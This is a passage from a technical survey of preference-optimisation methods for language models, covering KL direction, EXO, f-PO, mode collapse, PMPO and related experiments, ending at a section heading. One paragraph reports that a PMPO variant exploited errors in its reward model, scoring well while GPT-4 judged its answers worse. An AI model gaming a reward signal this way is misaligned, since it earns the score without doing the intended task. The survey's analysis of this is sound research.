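Minimising the forward KL amounts to maximum likelihood on responses sampled from π*, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Nobody can sample from π* directly, but the formula for π* turns the average into one over the reference policy:

KL(π*‖π) = constant − E[(exp(r(y)/β)/Z) log π(y)], with y drawn from π_ref.

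Developers can therefore sample responses once from the reference model, score them, and maximise their log-likelihood, weighting each one in proportion to exp(r/β). In the running example at β = 1, the weights are 0.46 for A, 1.26 for B and 3.43 for C. In a sample of 1,000 responses, the 600 As, 300 Bs and 100 Cs then count as 279, 379 and 343, matching the target policy's proportions.

The method wastes data when the weights are very uneven. At β = 1 the weighted sample is about as informative as 560 equally weighted responses. At β = 0.1 almost all the weight falls on the 100 Cs. A cruder version trains only on responses that pass some test. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret the filtering methods STaR and RAFT as approximate forward KL fits of this kind.

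Dongyoung Go and colleagues introduced a more general method, f-DPG, in 2023. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, give its gradient for any f-divergence from a target:

∇D_f(π‖π*) = E[f′(π(y)/π*(y)) ∇log π(y)], with y drawn from π.

This is an ordinary policy gradient in which −f′(π/π*) is the reward. For reverse KL, the reward equals log(π*/π) up to a constant, as does the KL-penalised RLHF reward divided by β. For forward KL, the reward is the ratio π*/π. At the reference policy in the running example, the logarithmic reward ranges from −0.77 for A to 1.23 for C, and the ratio ranges from 0.46 to 3.43. The ratio can become very large when the policy rarely gives a response that the target favours, which makes forward-KL gradient estimates noisy.

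f-DPG samples from the policy in training, so it is an online method in either direction. With forward KL, developers can replace those samples by a fixed set from the reference model, which turns the method back into weighted likelihood.

### EXO

Efficient exact optimisation (EXO) tries to minimise the reverse KL without sampling from the policy. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) takes K responses to a prompt from the reference model and defines two distributions over them. The rewards give p_r, proportional to exp(r/β), and the policy gives p_π, proportional to π/π_ref. EXO minimises KL(p_π‖p_r), which does not involve Z.

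Ji and colleagues prove that, as K approaches infinity, the gradient of this loss becomes the gradient of KL(π‖π*). In this limit, training moves in the same direction as RLHF, regardless of which policies the model can represent.

For preference pairs, K is 2 and the label replaces the reward. The winner's share is 1 − ε and the loser's is ε, where ε is small and keeps the divergence finite. The loss is the KL divergence from (σ(βρ), σ(−βρ)) to (1 − ε, ε), where ρ is again the margin.

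They trained Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the supervised model and with the preferred summaries in the dataset.

| Method | Trained on | Against supervised model | Against preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairs | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| EXO | pairs | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| PPO | reward model | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| DPO, K responses | reward model | 70.0% | 41.0% |
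| EXO, K responses | reward model | 88.5% | 64.0% |

EXO with a reward model also did better than sampling 128 responses from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest reward (83.5% and 60.0%). These gains are large, but Ji and colleagues used the same β for DPO and EXO, which may not suit both. On the film-review task, they compared the methods at equal KL divergence from the reference. EXO again obtained more reward, and that result is harder to attribute to the choice of β.

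### Which direction does DPO fit?

Ji and colleagues argue that DPO's results are weaker because it minimises the forward KL. They extend DPO to K responses with soft labels, so that its loss becomes −Σ p_r log p_π. This is the forward KL from p_r to p_π plus a constant, and as K grows its gradient approaches that of KL(π*‖π). Citing a proof from complexity theory, they add that an autoregressive model cannot express every distribution of the form π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, so minimising the forward and reverse KL should lead to different policies.

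The theorem is correct, but ordinary DPO has K = 2. With only two responses, each loss compares the probability that one beats the other under the labels with the corresponding probability under the policy. It does not compare whole policies.

Suppose that, in the two-word model, β = 1 and pairs are drawn from the reference policy with p = 0.5. DPO's best fit is p = 0.5, as the forward KL reading predicts. The best fit for pairwise EXO is also p = 0.5, so it is not mode-seeking in this example. Moving towards English improves the fit on pairs of English and mixed answers but worsens it equally on pairs of French and mixed answers, so favouring one language does not improve the overall fit. A second-order expansion shows that p = 0.5 stops being a minimum only when EXO compares at least five responses at a time.

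The directions do differ on pairs when raters disagree. Raters prefer B to A in 73.1% of comparisons, and DPO fits βρ = 1, the correct log-odds. Forward KL averages the conflicting labels arithmetically, which recovers the raters' frequencies. Reverse KL averages their logarithms, so pairwise EXO fits

βρ = (2p − 1) log((1 − ε)/ε),

where p is now the share of raters who prefer the first response. With ε = 0.001 this is 3.19, as though 96% of raters preferred B. Apart from the scale, it is IPO's optimum for a single pair. Pairwise EXO with one hard label per comparison therefore does not aim at the Bradley–Terry target policy, and its success on summaries must have some cause other than exact optimisation of the RLHF objective. Soft labels from a reward model avoid the problem.

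A smaller difficulty is that the pairwise loss multiplies the policy's log-ratio by β, as DPO does, instead of dividing the reward by β. Ji and colleagues show that this doesn't change the optimum for an unrestricted policy. For a restricted policy, the loss corresponds to a divergence between two tempered distributions, π^β π_ref^(1−β) and π_ref exp(r), both normalised. The policy that minimises this divergence need not maximise J.

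### f-PO

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, replace the two KL directions with an arbitrary f-divergence between policy and target. (In f-DPO, by contrast, the f-divergence is the penalty.) For pairs, their loss function is

ℓ(t) = (1 − ε) f(σ(t)/(1 − ε)) + ε f(σ(−t)/ε), where t = βρ.

The loss becomes DPO's when f(u) = −log u and ε tends to zero, and pairwise EXO's when f(u) = u log u. Other choices of f give new losses, including one based on Jeffrey's divergence, which is the sum of the forward and reverse KL.

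Han and colleagues call −log u the reverse KL, so they describe DPO as a reverse KL method. Ji and colleagues describe it as a forward KL method, but they are using a different naming convention for the same mathematics.

The f-PO paper presents its method as more principled than GPO, whose loss functions it regards as heuristic choices. f-PO does derive DPO and EXO from one formula, and a developer can select f for a stated reason. For pairs, however, every f-PO loss is still a scalar function of the margin, with the GPO form E[ℓ(βρ)], although ℓ is sometimes not convex. It constrains the probabilities of unseen responses no more than DPO does. Describing a policy as covering or seeking the modes of its target applies in the limit of many responses per prompt, and can mislead about pairs.

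The best reported result came from an α-divergence, one of a family that connects forward and reverse KL. With it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2. This is good evidence that the family contains useful losses, but not that they work by covering or seeking modes.

### Is the target to blame for lost diversity?

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the claim that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied because reverse KL is mode-seeking, a view that also motivated f-DPO. They say this intuition comes from very restricted models, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can fit both peaks with either forward or reverse KL. If its answers still lack variety, they argue, the target probably lacks it too.

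Their argument uses the ratio of two responses' probabilities under π*. When two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one e^100, or about 10^43, times as likely. When two responses have equal rewards, their ratio is the same as under the reference policy for every β, so a rare correct answer remains less likely than a common correct one. When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, the two responses are equally likely only when β equals the reward difference divided by the difference in log π_ref.

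For B and C in the running example, that value is 1/log 3, or 0.91, so C overtakes B between β = 1 and β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the target almost always answers C, so a model that fits it perfectly will have almost no diversity, whichever direction of KL it was trained with.

We can compare the effect of β with the effect of the KL direction by restricting the policy for A, B and C to the same form as the two-word model. The table shows the probability of C.

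| β | Target | Forward KL fit | Reverse KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.343 | 0.283 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | 0.660 | 0.630 | 0.644 |

Halving β more than doubles C's probability, while changing the KL direction alters it by at most 0.014. The running example therefore supports GX-Chen and colleagues, even though its policy cannot match the target. Direction was decisive in the two-word example because the target had two peaks with a gap between them. A real language model can choose its second word based on the first, so it could fit that target exactly. How often it meets targets it can't fit is an empirical question that the complexity proof does not settle.

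GX-Chen and colleagues also show that maximising reward with a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to fitting a target policy by forward KL. The gradient of the penalised objective contains a reward term averaged over the policy's own samples, and in general it does not match the gradient of the forward KL to any fixed target.

### Changing the target

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good responses become equally likely under the target. It selects an anchor z, the good response with the highest reference probability, and gives every good response y the reward

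r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

A developer has to decide how high an answer's reward must be for it to count as good. If B and C count as good in the running example, B is the anchor. At β = 0.1 the target then becomes almost exactly (0, 0.5, 0.5), instead of a policy that always answers C. This target gives C no extra weight for its higher reward, so expected reward falls from 2 to 1.5.

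In one test, Qwen2.5-3B received equal rewards for answering 1 or 2. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. Many MARA runs gave the two answers almost equally often. The experiment shows that a different target can preserve variety, but the shape of the ordinary target does not fully explain the collapse. With equal rewards, that target keeps the original model's odds of 1 against 2, so it always favours 1. Runs that settled on 2 must have done so because of noise or training dynamics.

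On open-ended chat, Qwen3-1.7B trained with MARA and a forward KL penalty produced 4.62 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, a common online method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. MARA's answers also scored higher under a reward model not used in training. Both differences are just under two standard errors. MARA showed no gain over GRPO on a measure based on the meaning of the answers.

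### Different divergences for one target

Kruszewski and colleagues take the opposite view, that the target is sound and the divergence causes the loss of diversity. Their target is the original model conditioned on a correct answer, which keeps the relative probabilities of all correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a defect, because rare correct answers stay rare. They disagree partly about whether diversity means preserving the variety the model already has, as Kruszewski and colleagues want, or making good answers equally common.

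Kruszewski and colleagues tested the effect of the divergence with α-DPG, a version of f-DPG that uses α-divergences. On the scale used earlier for f-DPO, α = 1 is forward KL and α = 0 is reverse KL. They number the scale the other way, so their 0.25 is 0.75 here. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 test problems. They called a problem hard if the original model solved it in fewer than 20% of attempts, and easy if it solved it in at least 80%.

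| Training | Medium problems that became easy | Hard problems no longer solved |
|---|---|---|
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 26 | 3 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.001 | 53 | 14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 62 | 21 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 34 | 3 |

The two α-DPG runs share a target, so their difference is good evidence that the divergence matters. Near reverse KL, the model became more reliable on problems of medium difficulty but lost more of the rare proofs that solved hard ones. The comparison with GRPO is less clear, because without a KL penalty every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however narrow. With a KL penalty, GRPO lost no more hard problems than the α-DPG run near forward KL, although it still fitted in the reverse direction. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' view that β matters a great deal. Nevertheless, α-DPG at α = 0.75 solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method tested.

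Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the divergences have different optima for this model or only follow different paths during training. They suggest moving gradually from forward to reverse KL during training. If the final model kept more variety than one trained near reverse KL throughout, that would suggest the path matters. They capped the rewards in the gradient because training near forward KL was otherwise unstable. They tested only one base model and one task.

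### Schedules and later evidence

*APO* (Wang, December 2025) tests a schedule of this kind. The method samples eight responses per prompt from the current policy and minimises an α-divergence between a reward-based distribution over them and the policy's distribution. The schedule starts at α = 0.9, near forward KL, and moves towards 0.35 only while the policy is both confident (low entropy) and improving in reward. The product of these two signals controls α, so α returns to the forward-KL end if a confident policy stops improving.

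The reason for scheduling α is that a policy should find the good responses before concentrating on them. In a test on school mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, the scheduled versions, a fixed α of 0.6 and two existing methods performed about equally well. Values of α below about 0.3 made the policy's entropy collapse with no clear gain in reward. These results are a reason to avoid the reverse-KL extreme, but they are no evidence that a schedule is better than a fixed intermediate value.

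Intermediate values of α may not give intermediate policies. In the two-word example, α = 0.5 selects p = 0.5, the same as forward KL, while α = 0.25 selects p of about 0.04 or 0.96. A schedule for α could therefore change the policy's behaviour suddenly partway through training.

Work from 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes GRPO's loss of variety to reverse KL. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising expected reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so the policy comes to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, with probabilities (0, 1/3, 2/3) in the running example. If training treats the divisor as a constant, the gradient is that of Σ r(y) log π(y), which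 fits the policy to this new target by forward KL. In that case the remedy changes both the target and the KL direction, so its success could not show which of the two had caused the collapse.

The most direct offline test comes from image generation. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained an image model on stored pairs with a forward KL objective that fits preferred and rejected images separately. With pairs from the reference model, it scored 0.84 on following prompts and 0.87 on rendering text, while FlowDPO, a version of DPO for such models, scored 0.81 and 0.74. With pairs from other sources, the results were mixed, and fine-tuning on the preferred images alone did better on several measures. FlowCPO's loss also cannot fall below zero, whereas a simplified FlowDPO loss can fall without limit, so the improvement in rendering text may come as much from that stability as from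 the direction of the KL divergence.

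## Learning from unpaired good and bad examples by expectation-maximisation

Weighted likelihood needs a score for every response, and DPO needs two responses to every prompt. Users often supply less, such as a single mark of good or bad on the one answer they saw. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference*, derived a method for such labels called PMPO, short for preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimisation. It accepts any mixture of good and bad examples and can learn from bad examples alone. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, revised the paper in March 2025 and retitled it *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*. (KTO and PIPA, which also use unpaired labels, appear in the next section.)

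### Splitting the probability of success

Let S be the event that a response succeeds, and p(S|y) the probability that response y succeeds. S has the same role as the optimality variable O in Korbak and colleagues' account of RLHF, but people can observe S. If 70% of users approve of a response, p(S|y) is 0.7, so developers don't have to assume that p(S|y) is proportional to an exponential of the reward. They can still make that assumption if they have a reward but no labels.

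PMPO starts from the aim of maximising the policy's success rate,

p_π(S) = Σ π(y) p(S|y).

For any distribution q over responses, the logarithm of this rate splits into two parts:

log p_π(S) = Σ q(y) log[π(y) p(S|y)/q(y)] + KL(q‖p_π(y|S)).

Here p_π(y|S) is the distribution of the policy's successful responses. The first part is the evidence lower bound from the earlier account of RLHF, and the KL term is the gap between that bound and the log success rate. Expectation-maximisation (EM) raises the bound by updating q and π in turn.

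**E-step.** Hold π at the reference policy and choose q to close the gap. The KL term is zero when q is the posterior given success:

q(y) = π_ref(y) p(S|y) / p_ref(S), where p_ref(S) is the reference policy's success rate.

**M-step.** Hold q fixed and change π to raise the bound. Only log π(y) depends on the policy, so this means maximising

Σ q(y) log π(y) = E[(p(S|y)/p_ref(S)) log π(y)], with y drawn from π_ref.

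The M-step therefore maximises the weighted likelihood from the previous section, with p(S|y) in place of exp(r/β). After the E-step, the bound equals the reference policy's log success rate. Any policy that raises the bound must succeed more often than the reference policy, because the bound never exceeds a policy's log success rate.

In the running example, with p(S|y) set to exp(r − 2) as before, the reference policy succeeds 29.2% of the time. One exact round of EM gives the RLHF target at β = 1, which succeeds 52.0% of the time. A second round, with that policy as the new reference, gives the target at β = 0.5, which succeeds 76.8% of the time. After k rounds the policy is the target for β = 1/k, so with this choice of p(S|y) the number of rounds controls how far the policy moves from the original reference, as β does in RLHF. If the rounds continue indefinitely, the policy converges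 to always answering C, because the original objective has no KL penalty.

RLHF uses the same bound differently. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes KL-regularised control as an E-step alone, in which the prior stays fixed and a neural network represents q. The network approximates the posterior by minimising reverse KL. EM instead computes the E-step exactly and uses the network only in the M-step, so the network approximates the posterior by minimising forward KL.

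### Earlier uses of EM in reinforcement learning

The method has a long history. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied an older procedure of Hinton's that does not follow the gradient of expected reward. By mapping it to a form of EM, they showed that under certain circumstances it is guaranteed to raise average reward, even when it takes large steps in the parameters. *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007) generalised their framework for robots and turned learning from immediate rewards into reward-weighted regression.

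PMPO derives directly from MPO, which *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) introduced. MPO alternates between optimising an auxiliary distribution q and optimising the policy, with a prior over the policy's parameters. As *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) describes it, the E-step finds the q with the highest estimated value within a small KL divergence of the old policy. The M-step then fits the policy to q by weighted likelihood while keeping KL(π_old‖π) small. *V-MPO* (2019) uses the same two steps but conditions on the event that the new policy improves on the old one.

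These methods give bad actions a small weight, but they never directly lower an action's probability. This matters little when a value function can grade every action, but it wastes much of the data when people only accept or reject actions.

### Turning successes into failures

With accept and reject labels, the M-step becomes ordinary likelihood training on the accepted responses. In the running example, this would ignore about 71% of the reference policy's responses.

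PMPO recovers information from the rejected responses through the identity p(S|y) = 1 − p(not S|y). Write b for the share of the reference policy's responses that raters reject. Substituting the identity into the M-step objective gives

(1/(1 − b)) E_ref[log π(y)] − (b/(1 − b)) E_rej[log π(y)],

where the first average runs over all responses from the reference policy and the second over the rejected ones. The first average equals −KL(π_ref‖π) plus a constant. Multiplying everything by (1 − b)/b, which does not move the optimum for a given prompt, leaves

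−E_rej[log π(y)] − (1/b) KL(π_ref‖π).

This objective does not use accepted responses, yet its maximiser is the same posterior. It lowers the probability of rejected responses and limits changes to the rest with a forward KL term. The KL term comes from the 1 in the identity, so without it the update is no longer an EM step. MPO's M-step contains a KL term in the same direction, but its purpose there is to stop the policy from losing randomness too quickly.

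Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/b with a constant β and combine both kinds of example:

J(π) = α E_acc[log π(y)] − (1 − α) E_rej[log π(y)] − β KL(π_ref‖π).

α sets the balance between accepted and rejected responses, and the first average runs over the accepted ones. β here weights KL(π_ref‖π), not the RLHF penalty KL(π‖π_ref), and its values are not comparable with those in earlier sections. (One appendix prints the KL term with the wrong sign. The version in the main text is correct.)

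The good and bad responses do not have to be paired. A prompt can have three good responses and one bad one, or just one response, labelled good or bad.

### How large β must be

When only rewards are available, PMPO accepts a response if its reward reaches a baseline, usually the average. In the running example, the reference policy's average reward is 0.5, so PMPO rejects A and accepts B and C. The exact posterior is then (0, 0.75, 0.25), the same policy found earlier by forbidding A.

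The paper contains no example of this kind, and the figures that follow are a calculation from its objective. For reject-only learning (α = 0), the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y) (β − p(not S|y)/0.6),

provided that this expression is never negative. For A it is 0.6β − 1, so β must reach 1/0.6, or 1.67. At exactly that value the policy is the posterior. At β = 2, the three weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so A still appears a fifth of the time.

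| Examples used | α | Exact β | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted only | 1 | 0 | (0.300, 0.525, 0.175) | (0.400, 0.450, 0.150) |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.83 | (0.100, 0.675, 0.225) | (0.350, 0.488, 0.163) |
| Rejected only | 0 | 1.67 | no optimum | (0.200, 0.600, 0.200) |

If β is above the exact value, the policy stays too close to the reference. Setting it below that value is worse, because the objective then grows without limit as A's probability approaches zero. Suppose each response has its own logit and β is zero. The first gradient step lowers A's logit and raises B's three times as much as C's, because B was three times as probable. If training continues, the policy ends up always answering B, even though C is the best response and nobody rejected it.

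Abdolmaleki and colleagues require β to exceed 1 − α, and their conference poster for *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* states this as β ≥ 1 for reject-only learning. This rule is necessary but not sufficient, because a response that raters always reject requires the stricter condition β ≥ (1 − α)/b. The two conditions agree only if raters reject everything. With A rejected, β = 1.2 satisfies the published rule, but the objective still has no maximum, and gradient ascent on separate logits again drifts towards always answering B.

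Their setting for reject-only learning, β = 2, is better than the rule. In most of their experiments they reject exactly half the responses, so 1/b is 2. For learning from both accepted and rejected responses, the same calculation gives 1, but their default is 0.5. At 0.5, the objective has no maximum if any response fails more than 75% of the time. Training can still work because in these experiments they replace the reference policy every few steps and draw new responses from it, so a response that has become rare stops appearing among the rejected ones.

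Another difficulty is that b varies between prompts. According to an appendix to the paper, the exact weight depends on the prompt, but the paper uses a constant for simplicity. The table shows how much this harms reject-only learning at β = 2, if raters always accept or always reject a given response.

| Share rejected under π_ref | Exact β | Share of bad responses after training at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
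| 90% | 1.11 | 80% |
| 60% | 1.67 | 20% |
| 50% | 2 | 0% |
| 10% | 10 | no optimum |

The policy improves least on hard prompts, where most responses fail. If all responses fail, the rejection term and the KL term balance, so the inference gives no direction for improvement and the policy stays at the reference. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest that negative-only learning could be particularly useful for difficult code or mathematics tasks where every sampled attempt fails. It could help there if the sampled failures don't represent what the model can do, or if the network generalises from them.

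Labels also omit the size of the reward. The posterior (0, 0.75, 0.25) keeps the original three-to-one odds of B against C because both pass the baseline. Its expected reward is 1.25, and its reverse KL from the reference policy is 0.92. The RLHF target at a penalty strength of 0.75 has a slightly higher expected reward, 1.26, and a divergence of only 0.53. A second round of labelling would correct for the omission, because the baseline would rise to the new average reward of 1.25 and B would fall below it. With an offline dataset, a second round is possible only if someone can label new responses.

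### Estimating the KL term

The forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses, so a developer who has only rejected responses cannot estimate it from them. On each rejected response, the rejection term would contribute −log π(y) and the KL estimate would contribute +β log π(y). At β = 2 these sum to +log π(y), so training would make the bad examples more likely.

For language models, Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoid this by computing the divergence token by token. At each position they compare the complete next-token distributions of the reference model and the policy, which cover every token the model might have written there. Only the preceding text comes from a sampled response. When complete distributions are unavailable, the method needs many other samples from the reference policy, which they name as its main limitation. These requirements make PMPO more demanding than DPO,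 which needs only the reference model's probability for each stored response.

The derivation also assumes that the labelled responses came from the reference policy. If they came from other models, likelihood training on the accepted ones fits a posterior whose prior is those other models. The rejected ones cause more trouble, because learning from them alone can require a very large β. For example, if a response is 100 times as common in the dataset as under the reference policy, raters always reject it, and they reject half of the dataset overall, reject-only learning would need β = 200 to have an optimum. PMPO therefore seems safest on stored responses that the starting model produced, unlike those in UltraFeedback.

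When the KL term is accurate, it constrains the policy in a way that pairwise losses cannot. Abdolmaleki and colleagues compare PMPO at α = 0.5 with IPO on preference pairs. Both losses raise log π(y_w) and lower log π(y_l) by equal amounts. IPO restrains the policy with a squared margin, which for pairs drawn from π_ref is on average twice the variance of log(π_ref/π). PMPO instead penalises the mean of log(π_ref/π), which is the forward KL.

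The squared margin did not penalise the earlier move from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) when the data compared only A with B, because a variance does not change when every value shifts by the same amount. The forward KL for that move is 0.226. PMPO's forward KL term therefore penalises the move and resists probability displacement. Adding the term to DPO would give DPO the same protection, so this is an argument for the term more than for the rest of PMPO.

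### Control tasks

The first experiments used standard mathematical functions with a known optimum. In each round the policy proposed four points, of which the best two counted as good and the other two as bad. Accept-only, reject-only and combined learning all found good solutions. DPO, trained on the best and worst of the four, did about as well as combined learning.

The next experiments used the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as making a humanoid run or stand. A second network learned to estimate the long-term value of actions, and its ranking of four proposed actions supplied the labels. PMPO matched or beat MPO. Learning only from rejected actions also worked well, even though the policy never received an example to imitate. DPO performed strongly when actions came from a discrete set, but with continuous actions drawn from a bell curve it needed a regularisation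 strength of 20, learned slowly and reached worse policies.

To test the role of the KL term, the researchers tried five values of β from 0 to 2. Accept-only learning was insensitive to β. Reject-only learning needed a value above 1 and could collapse without the KL term. Learning from both kinds of label worked across a range of values, but the best results generally required more than 0.5. The derivation predicts this ordering. The exact thresholds are harder to check, because the reference policy kept changing and each action's label depended on the three other actions that accompanied it.

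### Robot stacking from stored data

The experiment closest to offline preference training used a simulated robot arm that stacks coloured blocks. The data were 140,000 episodes recorded during an earlier training run, many of them bad. A value function, trained on all the episodes, labelled each action in the first 40,000 episodes as better or worse than average. Each recorded situation had only one action and at most one label, so DPO could not have used the data directly.

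The training objective combined three losses. The first raised the likelihood of accepted actions, the second lowered the likelihood of rejected actions, and the third trained the policy to imitate all 140,000 episodes (behavioural cloning). This third loss takes the place of the KL term.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning | 24 |
| Accepted actions and cloning | 26 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
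| Rejected actions and cloning | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Most of the gain comes from the rejected actions. Cloning reproduces both good and bad episodes, and the rejection term removes the bad behaviour and keeps the rest.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues concede that they built the dataset to make the effect strong. The accept-only runs had few good examples because only 40,000 episodes had labels, although the value function could have labelled the other 100,000. Training on the accepted actions from all the episodes would have been a harder test. The result shows that rejected examples can help a lot when good ones are scarce, but the gain is unlikely to be as large on a balanced text dataset.

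### Language models

In the language experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 500,000 prompts from real conversations. They sampled four responses to each prompt and ranked them with a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to human comparisons. They labelled the top two responses good and the bottom two bad. Training took about 4,000 steps of 128 prompts each.

Training on both kinds of label raised the reward faster than training on either alone, and was competitive with DPO. Learning from rejected examples alone worked if β was large enough, as in the control tasks. On held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's.

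The combined version was also the quickest to exploit errors in the reward model. Partway through training, its win rate under GPT-4 fell even though the policy had learned to score well with the reward model, and beyond that point faster optimisation is not an advantage. A comparison at equal KL divergence from the reference would show whether the combined version gets more quality for the same divergence or only diverges sooner.

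These runs provide weak evidence for offline use. The model generated new responses throughout training and the reward model judged each one, so mistakes that emerged during training could receive a negative label at the next step, which is impossible with stored responses. Each prompt also had two good and two bad responses by construction, which avoids the problem of a rejection rate that varies between prompts. The language experiments do not test how PMPO behaves without these two advantages, which a team with a fixed log of users' approvals and complaints would lack.

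### A Minecraft agent reverses the KL term

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without interacting with the game during training. It first learned a model that predicts what happens next in the game, then used PMPO to improve its policy on sequences generated by that model.

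Dreamer 4 labels each imagined step by whether it turned out better or worse than expected, then applies PMPO with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. The paper chose PMPO because it ignores the size of the difference, so tasks with large rewards do not dominate those with small ones. The trained agent obtained diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes and was the first to do so from offline data alone. Training in imagination consistently improved on imitation, but the comparison does not separate PMPO's contribution from that of the predictive model.

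The developers replaced the forward KL in the loss, KL(π_ref‖π), with the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), "to better constrain the policy to the space of reasonable behaviors". The intuition is sound, but PMPO's derivation relies on the forward KL to make learning from negative examples work, and the reverse KL cannot replace it on fixed data.

In the running example, as A's probability falls to zero and B and C keep the same odds relative to each other, the reverse KL rises only to 0.92. The reward for lowering A is unlimited, so no value of β gives the reject-only objective a maximum. Dreamer 4 avoids this problem because it keeps sampling actions from the current policy, so a bad action leaves the training data once the policy stops choosing it. An offline method that used the reverse KL term with stored rejections would lose that protection.

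### What a negative term contributes during training

Researchers still dispute whether lowering the likelihood of bad examples guides a model towards good ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, point out that an objective that only minimises the likelihood of bad responses has no lower limit and specifies no target. Any target must come from elsewhere, such as the model's existing preferences among the alternatives. The drift towards B in the running example is a case of this.

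Researchers devised a test of what each part of a loss does over a whole training run. At earlier checkpoints, they measure whether a small step on one part of the loss would make the finished model's responses more likely. They first tested negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the likelihood of unwanted responses but eases off once they have become much less likely than under the reference model. When they used NPO to make Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters forget selected facts, a small NPO step at every checkpoint would make the final responses more likely, which suggests that negative examples alone can lead a model in a steady direction.

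The results were different when losers were only one part of the loss. In DPO on UltraFeedback, the winners had most of the effect on prompts like those in training. On helpfulness prompts from a different dataset, the losers' term at first made the final responses less likely and later made them more likely, while the winners' term did the reverse. In PPO and GRPO, the negative updates partly offset the positive ones and had no consistent target.

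These measurements describe where training ends up, not the quality of the final responses, and they do not include PMPO, whose KL term gives it an explicit target. Still, they are a reason not to assume that PMPO's success when trained only on rejected examples explains what those examples do in the combined loss.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the balance between good and bad responses without a KL term. Their loss weights each response's log-likelihood by its reward minus a tunable baseline V. Raising V shifts the emphasis from reinforcing good responses to penalising bad ones.

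With rewards of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and responses drawn from the reference policy, reject-only PMPO has the same optimum as this loss with V = 1 − bβ. The exact β of 1/b gives V = 0, so rejected responses have no weight and training uses only the accepted ones. At β = 2 in the running example, V is −0.2, so the loss gives A a small positive weight and the policy still produces it a fifth of the time. If β is too small, V is positive and the loss pushes A down without limit. With unlimited samples, the forward KL term therefore sets the baseline. Its practical advantage is that developers can compute it over the whole vocabulary at each token, including words that appear in no labelled response.

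## Losses as measures of the difference between good and bad responses

Labelling responses as good or bad defines two distributions, one over accepted responses and one over rejected ones. PMPO uses them in separate likelihood terms. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) and binary classifier optimisation (BCO) instead train the implicit reward to distinguish good responses from bad ones. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such losses estimate a divergence between the two distributions.

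### Estimating a divergence with a scoring function

Good responses to a prompt have distribution p₊, bad ones have distribution p₋, and R is the ratio p₊/p₋. An f-divergence between p₊ and p₋ is the average of f(R) over bad responses. Computing it directly requires the probabilities, but it can be estimated using only samples and a function T that scores each response.

The derivation uses the convex conjugate f*(t), which is the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u. It follows that f(u) is at least ut − f*(t) for every t. Setting u = R(y) and t = T(y), multiplying by p₋(y) and summing over responses gives

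D_f(p₊‖p₋) ≥ E₊[T(y)] − E₋[f*(T(y))],

where E₊ and E₋ average over good and bad responses. The two sides are equal when T(y) = f′(R(y)). Training T to make the right-hand side as large as possible therefore estimates the divergence, provided T can take these values.

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and its generator is f(u) = ½|u − 1|. For scores between −½ and ½, f*(t) is simply t, so

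TV = max (E₊[T] − E₋[T]), with |T| ≤ ½.

For the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), rewriting the score as a probability T between 0 and 1 gives

2 JS − log 4 = max (E₊[log T] + E₋[log(1 − T)]).

(Haldar and colleagues print a minus sign between the two averages, but their proof has the correct plus.)

### The KTO and BCO losses

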